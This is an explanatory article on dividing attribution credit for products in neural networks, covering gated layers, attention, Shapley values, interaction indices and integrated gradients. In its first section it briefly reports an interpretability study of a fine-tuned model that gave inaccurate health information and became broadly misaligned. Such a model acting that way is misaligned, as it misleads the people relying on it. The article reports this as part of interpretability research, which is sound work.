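# Dividing credit for multiplicative interactions in neural networks, and whether the choice of rule changes safety conclusions

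## Why does a product have no single correct division of credit?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps. In a language model, the input is text split into pieces called tokens, and the output is a score for every token that might come next. An attribution is a number representing how much one component contributed to a chosen output. A component is any part that can receive credit: an input token, a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another), or a feature that researchers have extracted from the network's internal activity.

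Credit is easy to assign in a sum. If a score of 10 is the sum of 7 from one neuron and 3 from another, the attributions are 7 and 3, and hardly anyone would propose others. But networks also multiply internal quantities. When a score of 4.5 is 0.9 times 5, the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the 4.5 to credit to the 0.9. An attribution method needs a convention for this. Several defensible conventions exist, and they can give different answers even about which factor mattered more.

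### What an attribution measures, and why anyone wants one

A contribution makes sense only relative to some alternative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore defines an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference state that represents the absence of whatever might deserve credit. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for an image classifier and a vector of zeros for a text model. Researchers who study components inside a network often use a component's average activation over many prompts, or its value on a contrasting prompt, as the baseline.

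Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. They call this property completeness, but people who evaluate circuits inside networks use that word for something else, so conservation is the safer name. It is also the usual name in work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that passes an output score backward through the network and divides it among the components of each layer. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares the property to the conservation of electric charge, since each neuron passes on exactly as much credit as it received.

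Attributions are useful mainly because a large model has too many components to test each one directly by overwriting its activation, running the network again and seeing what changes. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers used attributions as a filter. They started from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly. Their tool for splitting the model's activity into features typically yields two million of them. They computed attributions on 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and kept the 100 features whose attributions differed most between the two. They then tested only those features causally, by pushing the activations along each one and grading what the model wrote. The top feature, which they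 associate with provocative and extreme rhetoric, increased misalignment by 53% in a separate model that had shown none.

A feature ranked 101st would never have reached the causal test, so the attribution formula, including how it handles products, can affect the result even when an experiment follows.

### Where networks multiply

Most current language models use multiplication in their feed-forward layers, which are gated MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) gives the formula for the most popular version, SwiGLU. The layer computes two projections of the same input x, xW and xV, passes xW through a smooth function called Swish, multiplies the result by xV element by element, and applies a third matrix to the product. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU is standard in many open models, including Llama 3,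 DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Swish itself multiplies a number by a squashed copy of that number, so each element of a SwiGLU layer multiplies three quantities that all depend on x.

The terms gate and signal come from an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). At each step, an LSTM updates its memory by scaling the new content by one gate and the old memory by another, where each gate is a number between 0 and 1. The factor that a gate scales is called the signal. Newer recurrent models also have gates. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) describes how each block in Mamba multiplies the output of its sequence-processing part by a gate that depends on the input.

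An attention head multiplies twice. It first takes the dot product of a query vector at position i with a key vector at each position j, and a softmax function turns these products into weights A_ij that sum to one over j. It then multiplies each weight by v_j, the content available at position j, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the result at position i as the sum of A_ij times v_j over j. They stress that the choice of positions is completely separable from the choice of what to carry. Separate matrices do control the two choices, but this does not separate the credit, because the output is still a sum of weights multiplied by content.

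Normalisation layers divide activations by their standard deviation, which amounts to multiplying them by a scale factor computed from those same activations. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that several attribution methods treat this standard deviation as a constant, so the scale gets no credit.

### The term without an owner

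Take the simplest case, a single gate g and a single signal s with output f = g·s. At the baseline they have the values g0 and s0. Write Δg for the change in the gate and Δs for the change in the signal. Then

f = (g0 + Δg)(s0 + Δs) = g0s0 + s0Δg + g0Δs + ΔgΔs

and the change from the baseline output is

f − g0s0 = s0Δg + g0Δs + ΔgΔs.

The term s0Δg is how much the output would have gained if only the gate had changed, so it belongs to the gate. Likewise, g0Δs belongs to the signal. The last term, ΔgΔs, is the interaction term. It is zero unless both factors change from their baselines, so the same reasoning doesn't assign it to either one. Similarly, lengthening both sides of a rectangle adds a strip along each side, plus a corner piece that neither change would have produced alone.

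If the gate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the signal from 1 to 5, the output rises from 0.2 to 4.5, a change of 4.3. The gate's own term is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 and the signal's own term is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The interaction term is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so almost two thirds of the change can't be clearly credited to either input alone.

Changing the factors one at a time does not settle the division, because the credit depends on the order. If the gate changes first, while the signal is still at 1, the gate is credited with 0.7. The signal then changes with the gate at 0.9 and is credited with 3.6. If the signal changes first, it is credited with 0.8 and the gate with 3.5. In both cases, the interaction term is credited to the factor that changes second. The network computes the product in one step, so both orders describe it equally well. Splitting the interaction term evenly gives 2.1 to the gate and 2.2 to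 the signal. This split is also the average over the two orders and, for two factors, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory.

All these answers belong to one family. Give the gate a fraction λ of the interaction term and the signal the rest:

gate = s0Δg + λΔgΔs, signal = g0Δs + (1 − λ)ΔgΔs.

The gate's credit and the signal's credit add up to the full change for every λ, so conservation does not determine λ. The gate's credit minus the signal's is (s0Δg − g0Δs) + (2λ − 1)ΔgΔs. A rank reversal, where two conventions disagree about which component contributed more, is possible whenever the interaction term is larger in absolute value than the gap between the two owned terms. In the example, the gap is 0.1 and the interaction term is 2.8. The signal leads for λ below about 0.52 and the gate leads above it, so the even split puts the signal ahead by 0.1.

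The amount of credit in dispute depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a gate of 0.8 and a signal of 4.5, the owned terms would be 0.45 and 0.40 and the interaction term only 0.05. The interaction term is the product of the two changes, so when both are small, it is smaller still. If the baseline is zero for both factors, the owned terms disappear and the whole output of 4.5 is interaction. This case matters because zero is a very common baseline, often an implicit one.

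Credit can depend heavily on the order of the changes even when the output barely moves. If the gate falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while the signal rises from 1 to 5, the output rises only from 0.9 to 1.0. But the gate's credit is −0.7 if it moves first and −3.5 if it moves second. The signal's credit is 0.8 in the first case and 3.6 in the second, so the total is 0.1 either way.

### The conventions in use

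The table lists the main conventions, applied to the whole output of 4.5 with a baseline of zero.

| Convention | Credit to the gate | Credit to the signal | With g = 0.9 and s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | none | gs | 0 and 4.5 |
| Half | gs/2 | gs/2 | 2.25 and 2.25 |
| Proportional to size | gs × g/(g + s) | gs × s/(g + s) | 0.69 and 3.81 |
| Interaction reported separately | s0Δg | g0Δs | 0 and 0, plus 4.5 for the pair |
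| Gradient times input | gs | gs | 4.5 and 4.5 |

The signal-take-all rule amounts to treating the gate as a constant fixed at its actual value, so Δg in the identity is zero and there is no interaction term. Applying the rule requires choosing which factor is the gate. That choice is natural in an LSTM but less so elsewhere. For example, Shazeer's paper also describes a "bilinear" layer, which multiplies xW by xV with no activation function on either. The two factors are interchangeable, so calling one of them the gate is arbitrary.

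The half rule does not have this difficulty. It halves the entire product, whereas the even split assigns each factor its own term and halves only the interaction term. For the change of 4.3, the half rule would give each factor 2.15, while the even split gives 2.1 and 2.2. The two rules agree when the baseline is zero.

Reporting the interaction separately is the most transparent option but the least convenient. In the original example, it assigns 0.7 and 0.8 to the individual components and 2.8 to the pair. Someone who wants to rank single components still has to decide what to do with the 2.8, and a network with many components has far more pairs than components.

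Gradient times input fails on its own terms. The gradient of an output with respect to a component is the rate at which the output changes as the component changes, and the method multiplies this rate by the component's value. For f = g·s the rate with respect to g is s, so the gate gets g·s. The signal gets g·s as well. The credits sum to 9.0 for an output of 4.5. With a baseline other than zero, the natural version multiplies each gradient by the change from the baseline, and the total is

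sΔg + gΔs = s0Δg + g0Δs + 2ΔgΔs.

This method credits the owned terms correctly but counts the interaction term twice. In the example, the gate gets 3.5 and the signal gets 3.6, for a total of 7.1, although the product changes by only 4.3. Taking the gradients at the baseline instead would give them 0.7 and 0.8, which omits the interaction term.

The values 3.5 and 3.6 are each correct on their own. Setting the gate back to 0.2 while the signal stays at 5 lowers the output by exactly 3.5. But the two values can't be read as shares of one total. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a formula of this type, with the average activation as the baseline, and caution that it is a decent approximation only if the gradient stays mostly constant between the baseline and the actual value. For a product, the gradient with respect to the gate is constant as long as the signal is fixed. The approximation can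 fail when the component under study feeds both factors, as the input of a gated MLP does, because changing that component can change the signal too.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prove that the doubling occurs in Mamba's gates. They replace the other nonlinear parts with local linear versions, which leaves both factors proportional to the block's input. The product is then quadratic in that input, so gradient times input returns twice the relevance that entered from above. They call this "a spurious doubling" and remove it with the half rule, which treats half of the product as a constant. In their tests on a Mamba language model and a vision model, gradient times input severely violated conservation. The corrected method nearly satisfied it, and they attribute the remaining gap to constant terms in the layers.

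Dividing by two would correct the doubling only if it were uniform, but it compounds across layers. Two such gated layers in a row, with no path around them, make the product a fourth power of the input and multiply the credit by four. Real networks have paths around each layer, so some of the signal passes through many gates and some through few, and the inflation differs from component to component. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) reports a related failure in attention, where gradient times input also breaks conservation, so some heads may be over- or underrepresented in the explanation.

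The proportional rule conserves credit, but it depends on units. Multiplying the gate by 10 to get 9 and dividing the signal by 10 to get 0.5 leaves the product at 4.5 and everything computed from it unchanged, but raises the gate's credit from 0.69 to 4.26. In a bilinear layer, one can make this change by rescaling the weights, so the rule would pick different factors as the important one in two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues rule out this kind of dependence with their axiom of implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two networks with identical outputs on all inputs.

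Arras and colleagues tested a slightly different version on LSTMs that compares the inputs to the gate's and the signal's activation functions. Those functions are fixed, so nobody can rescale their inputs freely. The comparison is still odd, because an LSTM gate whose input is 0 is half open, yet the rule gives it no credit.

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so each factor's contribution can be measured separately. In the example, log f rises by log 4.5 for the gate and log 5 for the signal, which gives them 48% and 52% of the credit, and rescaling either factor doesn't change these shares. But logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, and signals inside networks are often negative. The larger problem is that a transformer adds the outputs of its layers and heads, as Elhage and colleagues describe, and credit measured in logarithms for each product does not add up across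 that sum. One could convert the percentages back into shares of 4.3, but this conversion would be another convention.

In practice, methods mix conventions. In a transformer, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats the attention pattern and the normalisation scale as constants, but halves the credit at multiplicative gates. Algebraically, all three operations multiply two quantities that depend on the input. There may be good reasons to handle them differently, but those reasons can't come from the algebra.

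### An older problem in genetics and physics

Geneticists argued about the same interaction term decades before anyone applied it to neural networks, when they asked how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Richard Lewontin held that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much of a single event each one caused. Counting bricks is a fair way to compare two bricklayers who built a wall together, but it makes no sense to compare a bricklayer with the man who prepared the mortar by measuring how much of each material went into the wall. He thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes.

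The standard way around this was the analysis of variance. It sets aside the question about the individual and measures how much of the variation in a population goes with differences in genes, differences in environment, and an interaction between them. Lewontin objected that these shares describe a particular population at a particular time and reveal little about how the causes work. For example, suppose the gate is equally often 0.2 and 0.9, and the signal, independently, is equally often 1 and 5. The gate then accounts for 39% of the variance in the output, the signal for 43% and the interaction for 17%. If the signal is instead 5 in nine cases out of ten, the gate's share rises to 81% and the signal's falls to 14%, although the mechanism is still f = g·s.

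Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. Here, the variance is 2.80 when the two values of the signal are equally common, and holding the signal fixed at 5 raises it to 3.06. He allowed one exception, for causes whose effects add, so that changing one makes the same difference whatever the state of the other. Two factors that both vary and are multiplied together never meet that condition. His warning also applies to attribution with any baseline that is an average over prompts, because a different set of prompts changes the average and therefore the size of all three terms.

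In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober considers whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can settle this because Newton's law gives the gravitational force from mass, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from charge, and the two forces add. Causes that multiply can't be separated this way. A gate of 0.9 with no signal produces nothing that could be counted as the gate's contribution. The same problem arises within gravity, because the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, and Newton's law doesn't determine how much of that force each mass supplies.

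Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, calls it widely accepted that crediting either genes or environment for one individual's trait makes no sense, but that one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. The current dispute is about how to measure responsibility for variation. In another article Northcott extends Lewontin's critique of the analysis of variance and proposes a different measure of causal strength.

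More data cannot determine how to divide credit for a product. Lewontin wanted to replace variance shares with the full table of outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can obtain that table for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in several environments. For a network, researchers can routinely obtain it by setting the gate and the signal to any values and reading off the output. In this example, the output is 0.2 with both at baseline, 0.9 with only the gate raised, 1.0 with only the signal raised, and 4.5 with both raised. Those four numbers are everything there is to know about this product and this baseline, and they are compatible with every value of λ. Sundararajan and colleagues reached a similar view of attribution in general. They found no empirical test that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model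 or from the side effects of altering the input, so they instead stated in advance what properties a fair division should have.

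## What do the axioms of fair division settle?

The best-known list of such properties comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's earnings among its members. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proved that four requirements leave only one possible division, the Shapley value. To apply it to a network, we treat each component as a team member and write F(S) for the output when the components in a group S have their actual values and all others stay at their baselines. For the gate and the signal, F takes the four output values given above (0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.5).

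### Symmetry does the splitting

Suppose the n components switch from baseline to actual value one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of component i is the average change in output at the moment when i switches:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S switch before i. Four axioms single out this formula:

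- Efficiency: the credits add up to the change in output from the baseline. This is conservation under another name.
- Symmetry: two components get equal credit if each adds the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the output gets no credit.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two functions, the credit for the sum is the sum of the credits.

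Additivity lets us divide the three terms of the product separately. The signal is a dummy in the gate's own term of 0.7, so efficiency gives that whole term to the gate. The signal gets its own term of 0.8 in the same way. Neither factor alone adds anything to the interaction term of 2.8, so symmetry requires the even split of 1.4 each.

Without symmetry, the other three axioms allow the gate to receive any fixed fraction λ of the interaction term, so at a zero baseline the choice between the signal-take-all rule and an even split depends only on symmetry. The other three axioms do rule out gradient times input, which violates efficiency, and shares based on logarithms, which violate additivity. The proportional rule is not a function of F, because rescaling the factors changes its answer but leaves all four outputs the same.

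### Is a gate entitled to equal treatment?

At a zero baseline, removing either the gate or the signal reduces the output from 4.5 to 0, so any reason to credit them unequally must come from outside F.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) puts such reasons into the formula by letting the user give some orders more weight than others in the average. Two factors have only two orders, so if the signal switches first with weight λ, the gate gets a fraction λ of the interaction term. Every convention with λ between 0 and 1 is therefore an asymmetric Shapley value.

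The paper's main reason for preferring some orders is causal knowledge. If one feature is known to cause another, the method counts only the orders in which the cause comes before the effect. This still leaves a choice, because one might prefer to assign the shared contribution either to root causes or to immediate ones, as *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) points out. The causal reason also doesn't carry over well to gates, because a gated MLP computes its gate and its signal side by side from the same input, and neither causes the other. *Asymmetric Shapley values* is explicitly about causal structure in the data, in contrast to work that treats the model's own computation as the causal process and finds ordinary Shapley values sufficient for that purpose.

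Correlation is another reason to drop symmetry. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) notes that Shapley values may fail to distinguish heavily correlated features, and a gate and a signal that depend on the same input may well be correlated. But the remedy again requires somebody to pick a weighting of orders. Symmetry seems merely to reflect a lack of further information, so it is a reasonable default but a weak argument against someone who has such information, for instance about what gates do in a particular network.

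### One term for every group

With more than two components, it helps to separate the accounting from the payout. The Harsanyi dividend of a group, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of the output that appears only when the whole group is present. To compute it, take F(S) and subtract the baseline output and the dividends of all smaller groups inside S. Written out,

H(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} F(T).

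For the gate and signal, the dividends are the three terms of the original identity. In general, n components have 2ⁿ − 1 dividends, so three components have seven. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group.

How to separate a function into interaction terms is much less controversial than how to divide those terms among the inputs. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) extend the dividends to functions of continuous inputs and prove that only one complete set of interaction terms satisfies a few modest conditions. One condition is that a group of inputs has no term of its own if the output stays constant whenever all inputs outside the group are at baseline. They then translate the axioms into rules for dividing the terms. Efficiency requires each term to be distributed in full, the dummy axiom limits it to members of its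 group, additivity requires it to be divided independently of the other terms, and symmetry requires the shares to be equal.

Many attribution methods that look unrelated are different rules for dividing the same terms among the input variables. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) use a Taylor expansion around the baseline to write the network's output as a sum of products of powers of the input changes. A term such as (x₁ − b₁)²(x₂ − b₂), where b is the baseline, involves variables 1 and 2. They prove that the terms involving exactly the variables in a group add up to that group's Harsanyi dividend. They express each of the fourteen methods as a set of weights on these terms.

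Their example is a classifier for study rooms with the output 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. The Shapley value gives the book the 3 from its own term and a third of the 2 from the shared term. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time and measures the drop in output, gives the book 3 + 2 = 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, so it counts the shared term three times. Integrated gradients divides each Taylor term in proportion to the powers of its variables, so here it also splits the shared term into thirds.

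On a product of variables, gradient times input counts the interaction term twice, just as occlusion does. Their scheme lists it as crediting each variable only with its own first-order term, but they derive this by treating the network as linear.

Deng and colleagues judge the methods by three principles: a variable's independent effect is credited entirely to that variable, an interaction is credited only to the variables involved, and those variables' shares add up to the whole interaction. The Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy all three, while occlusion violates the third. However, a rule also satisfies them if it gives the gate only its own 0.7 and gives the signal the rest. The principles exclude double counting and misdirected credit, but they do not determine how the variables involved should split an interaction.

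An equal split is also not always intuitive. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley value credits each input with half of the output, 2¹⁰¹, because setting either one to zero makes the output zero. They call this "unsophisticated" and prefer integrated gradients, which gives x₁ a share of 100/101. Their objection is fair if we want to know how the function behaves between the baseline and the input, but the two inputs are interchangeable if we only want to know what happens when each is present or absent.

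### Grouping changes the shares

The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one component. A simplified attention head can be written as a product of three factors, q·k·v, where the query q and the key k set the weight on some content v. (A real head first applies a softmax to the query–key products.) If the product is 12 and the baseline is zero, only the full group has a nonzero dividend, so each factor gets 4.

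If we divide the credit in two stages, first between v and the pair (q, k) and then within the pair, v gets 6 and q and k get 3 each. This is the Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. It averages each factor's credit over only the orders in which the members of a group switch consecutively. Four of the six orders qualify: qkv, kqv, vqk and vkq. The last factor to switch gets the whole 12, and v is last in two of these orders, while q and k are last in one each.

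The grouping can change which component ranks first. Suppose another head adds 5 to the same score, so its credit is 5 under either scheme. That head ranks above v when the three factors split the product equally, but below v when q and k form a group.

Any rule that conserves credit and treats symmetric factors equally, not just the Shapley value, must give each of three factors a third. If q·k is then treated as a single component, the same rule must give it half, although q and k had two thirds between them. Merging components can therefore change their total credit under any such rule. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) discusses the property of keeping this total unchanged under the name 2-efficiency. The Banzhaf value, which averages a component's marginal contribution over all groups with equal weight, has this property but does not conserve credit. It assigns 3 to each factor,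 for a total of 9 out of 12.

The same question arises for gated MLPs. The gate in a SwiGLU layer is itself a product, so an analyst can count two factors in the layer or three. With a baseline of zero for every factor, the gate gets half the credit if it is counted as one factor and two thirds if it is counted as two, although the layer computes the same thing. Grouping the factors by role seems more sensible than counting multiplications, but the axioms don't require it.

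### Crediting pairs as well as single components

An interaction index avoids part of the problem by giving credit to groups of components. Listing every dividend would remove the need to split any of them, but the number of dividends doubles with each added component. In practice the user sets a maximum group size, often two, and the index needs a rule for handling the dividends of larger groups.

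The three main indices build on the quantity

Δ_ij(T) = F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T),

which is the interaction between i and j when the components in T are already present. For q and k in the example, it is 0 without v and 12 with v.

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens developed in its general form, treats the pair as one component and averages Δ_ij(T) over random orders, where T is the set of components that come before the pair. With three factors, v comes before the pair in half of the orders, so every pair gets 6. The single factors keep their Shapley values of 4.

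Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that such credits do not sum to the output. The pairs alone receive 18 for a product of 12, and for a product of n factors they receive n/2 times the output. Their index restores conservation with an extra axiom, which gives the dividends of groups above the maximum size only to groups of exactly that size. A single factor then gets only what it contributes alone, which is 0 here, and each of the three pairs gets 4.

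Tsai and colleagues start from another property of the Shapley value, which is that it solves a regression problem. The problem is to find one number per component so that, for each group S, the sum over its members comes as close as possible to F(S), with an exact match for the empty and the full group. Faith-Shap adds one number for each pair and solves the problem again. For the product of three factors, their formula gives each pair 6 and each single factor −2. The approximation is off by 2 for every single factor and every pair, and exact for all three factors together.

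| Index, with groups limited to pairs | Each single factor | Each pair | Total for a product of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 4 (1/3) | 6 (1/2) | 30 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 4 (1/3) | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | −2 (−1/6) | 6 (1/2) | 12 |

Shapley–Taylor gives the most natural reading of this case, since no factor has any effect alone. A negative credit for q is a correction that makes the pair terms fit better. It is hard to interpret as a contribution, because switching q on never lowers the output.

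Other cases favour Faith-Shap. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people and a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap assigns −0.091 to each pair, close to the built-in friction. Shapley–Taylor assigns +0.1, as if people worked better together. It gives individuals nothing, because one person alone produces nothing, so it must divide the total of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives exactly 0. Three indices with respectable axioms therefore give a negative, a positive and a zero interaction for the same task.

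This disagreement arises because the four Shapley axioms, in their natural extension to groups, no longer determine a unique answer, so each index needs a further principle. Grabisch and Roubens derive the credit of larger groups from that of smaller ones and give up efficiency, Dhamdhere and colleagues assign the excess to the largest allowed groups, and Tsai and colleagues require the best approximation. For a product of only two factors, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 0.7 to the gate, 0.8 to the signal and 2.8 to the pair. They can differ only when the network contains interactions larger than the groups the user allows.

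### What it costs to compute interactions in a language model

An exact calculation needs the output for every possible group, so it is feasible only for a handful of components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this calculation for five instruction components of a language-model agent, which have 32 combinations. The interference between components reversed when the model changed from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion. The paper also found 183 violations of diminishing returns, cases in which a component helped more when others were already present. Repeatedly adding whichever component looks best is therefore unreliable, even when there are only five to choose from.

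A prompt can have hundreds of words, and even 100 inputs form about 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier interaction indices scaled only to about 20 inputs. Its method reaches about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter. It masks many different subsets of the input and records the model's output for each. The masks follow an error-correcting code, so the method can identify which inputs belong to a large interaction from these outputs, without checking every group.

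The tests of SPEX used film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output under random masks up to 20% better than methods that give each part of the input a single number. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, while SPEX identifies the double negative.

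One of their cases shows how the choice can affect a diagnosis. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This interaction suggests, more clearly than SHAP's scores for single words, that the model had overfitted to the familiar puzzle. But this is one prompt, and Kang and colleagues warn against over-interpreting such results.

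SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by a factor of about ten. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's responses to masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs. In the paper's samples from two tasks, more than 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one input from a top interaction were also top interactions.

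That finding depends partly on how the methods measure interactions. Both use Fourier coefficients rather than Harsanyi dividends. Fourier coefficients compare outputs for odd and even numbers of masked inputs. A pure product of three factors has a single dividend but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the factors. One would therefore expect this hierarchy from a network full of products, and it does not show that the smaller groups have effects of their own.

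Butler and colleagues also applied their method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a multiple-choice test. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more significant in deeper layers. They could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions than when they used a linear regression with one coefficient per head. This is direct evidence that single-component scores can miss information that matters for an intervention, although the experiment tested whole heads and not the factors inside them.

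It is harder to check whether the groups are the right ones. Kang and colleagues compared the interactions SPEX found with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary to answer a question, and SPEX recovered more of those sentences than other indices did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations list sentences without grouping them, whereas SPEX outputs combinations. The score counts how many sentences in the top interactions were marked, so it doesn't show whether the model combined them as SPEX indicates.

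The axioms also assume that F(S) has one value, but a model that generates text by sampling can answer the same prompt differently each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that some implementations then cannot guarantee the Shapley properties. Attributing a next-token score largely avoids this problem, because the network computes the score before any sampling.

### From groups back to a ranked list

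An index that reports pairs shows joint effects, but many uses require a single list of components. The two million features that the OpenAI researchers had to filter form about two trillion pairs.

To convert group credits into a list of credits for single factors, a user must choose how to split shared credit, which the index was meant to avoid. If the user shares each pair's credit equally between its members, both indices give each factor in the product of 12 a credit of 4. Shapley–Taylor gives it half of two pairs worth 4, and Faith-Shap gives it −2 plus half of two pairs worth 6. The results agree because both indices satisfy the group versions of Shapley's axioms, equal sharing preserves those axioms, and only one division satisfies all four. If the user favours the signal v, the result depends on the index as well as the split. Giving v all the credit for its pairs and splitting only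 the pair (q, k) leaves v with 8 under Shapley–Taylor and 10 under Faith-Shap.

Butler and colleagues avoid the list by searching for the set of inputs whose joint removal would change the output most. But the best set depends on its size. When the product of q, k and v contributes 12 and a separate head adds 5, the best single component to keep is the head, because one factor of the product yields nothing alone. The best three to keep are q, k and v, so no single ranking gives the best choice at both sizes.

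## When do path methods depart from an even split?

The Shapley value depends only on outputs where each component is at either its baseline or its actual value. Path methods also use the values in between. They move the components gradually from baseline to actual value and, at each small step, credit each component with the change in output that its own movement causes. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all components together along a straight line. It agrees with the Shapley value on a plain product, but on other functions the two can differ widely, even in sign.

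Path methods are appealing partly because they require relatively little computation. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient computations. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 inputs, a Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs of the network for a single random order.

### A straight line splits a product evenly

Write x for the actual values, x′ for the baseline and α for the fraction of the way from one to the other. The credit to component i is

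IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the component's total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line. The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), because at every step the components' contributions add up to the change in F.

For f = g·s, the gradient with respect to the gate is the signal, which equals s0 + αΔs at fraction α. Therefore

gate = Δg ∫₀¹ (s0 + αΔs) dα = s0Δg + ½ΔgΔs

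signal = Δs ∫₀¹ (g0 + αΔg) dα = g0Δs + ½ΔgΔs.

Along a straight-line path, each factor gets its own term and half of the interaction term. In the running example, where the gate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the signal from 1 to 5, the average signal along the path is 3 and the average gate is 0.55. The gate's credit is therefore 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and the signal's is 4 × 0.55 = 2.2, the same as under the Shapley value.

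In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the two methods give the same attributions for a product of any number of factors and any baseline. Baseline Shapley switches factors from their baseline to their actual values in a random order, which is equivalent to switching each at its own random time between 0 and 1. At time α, each of the other factors has switched with probability α, so their product is on average the same as if each had moved a fraction α of the way, as in Integrated Gradients. The same holds for sums of products, as long as no variable appears twice in the same product.

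### Choosing a path is choosing a convention

A path that moves one factor at a time gives the same credits as changing the factors in that order, so the factor that moves last gets the whole interaction term.

Curved paths can produce any split between these extremes. Suppose that at time t the gate has covered a fraction tᵃ of its change and the signal a fraction tᵇ. Integrating as before gives the gate a fraction λ = a/(a + b) of the interaction term. With a = 3 and b = 1, the gate lags behind the signal and gets three quarters of the interaction term, so the credits are 2.8 and 1.5.

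Axioms narrow this choice less than one might hope. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only ones that satisfy conservation, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the argument for this claim fails. The argument relies on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, and neither assumption holds for networks. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result by adding an axiom that forbids negative credit when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy all the axioms are exactly the averages over paths on which no component reverses direction. For a product of two factors, these methods again allow every λ from 0 to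 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues then use a narrow form of symmetry to single out the straight line. It requires equal credit for two interchangeable variables only if they have the same baseline and the same actual value, which isn't true of the gate and the signal in the running example. Lerma and Lucas (2021) examined the uniqueness claim in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, and Lundstrom and colleagues credit them with pointing out that other single paths also satisfy all the axioms.

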